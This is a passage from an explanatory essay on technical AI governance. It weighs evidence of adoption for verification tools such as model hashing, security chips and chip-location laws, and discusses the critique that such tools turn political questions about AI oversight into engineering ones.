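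The field clearly meets only one of the four signs, and only partly. It looks like a young engineering specialty with a trading zone at its edge, which is reasonable two years after its founders named it.

### Who uses the tools

Companies already use some of the components. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, identifies each one by a content hash, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later check that the model has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that companies without such a system could build one. Their argument is convincing for a single model file, but less so for a service that combines several models, filters and hidden instructions.

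Chromebooks and data centres use OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip that lets owners control what software runs on their machines. Manufacturers adopted it for ordinary computer security, so its success shows that the hardware works but not that anyone has used it to govern AI. Reuel and colleagues called the use of hardware for AI governance largely unproven.

Governments have mostly used the simplest tools, such as testing models and setting compute thresholds. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that relies on cryptographic proof of where a chip is, had passed a House committee almost unanimously by March 2026. Soder announced in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* that government AI bodies from the US, Britain, Canada and the EU would take part in the 2025 workshop. That suggests official interest, but a regulator refusing to renew an approval because a certificate didn't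 match would be a better sign.

### Engineering and politics

Critics object that work of this kind turns political questions into engineering ones. Relying on technical fixes for social problems is usually called "techno-solutionism". In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the EU AI Act with the ethics guidelines that preceded it and the code of practice that followed. They argue that the EU treats conflicts over values as risks for experts to classify and manage, and that the code makes large technology companies partners in governing themselves.

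Their evidence is a close reading of three official documents, so it shows more about how the EU describes AI than about what regulators do. They also criticise European policy, not technical AI governance as a field. But the hospital's case shows why the objection matters. With a perfect certificate, the hospital would know that the company had changed the model overnight, but it would not gain the right to refuse the change, keep the old version for six months or claim compensation. Somebody would still have to decide whether it should have those rights, and that decision would be just as political.

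Reuel and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that relying on technical fixes can reduce democratic oversight. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that reveals secret training runs could be used to spy on people with legitimate reasons to own it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, interface's version of the paper for policymakers, repeats that a purely "techno-solutionist" approach is unlikely to succeed. The authors also say they take no position on whether the policies their tools would serve are desirable. That is reasonable in a catalogue, but a catalogue still influences what people work on, and only experts drew this one up.

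The objection applies to some tools more than others. Attestation requires the company to build and run the system that vouches for it, which gives the company the kind of role in its own oversight that Oleart and Flores Moleón fear. Fingerprinting proves less, but outsiders can do it without permission, so they rely less on the company's word. A regulator choosing between them is also choosing whom to trust, and should not leave that choice to the engineers. Nor should engineers set the triggers alone. They can measure how far a chatbot's answers have drifted, but doctors and patients should have a say in how much drift is too much.
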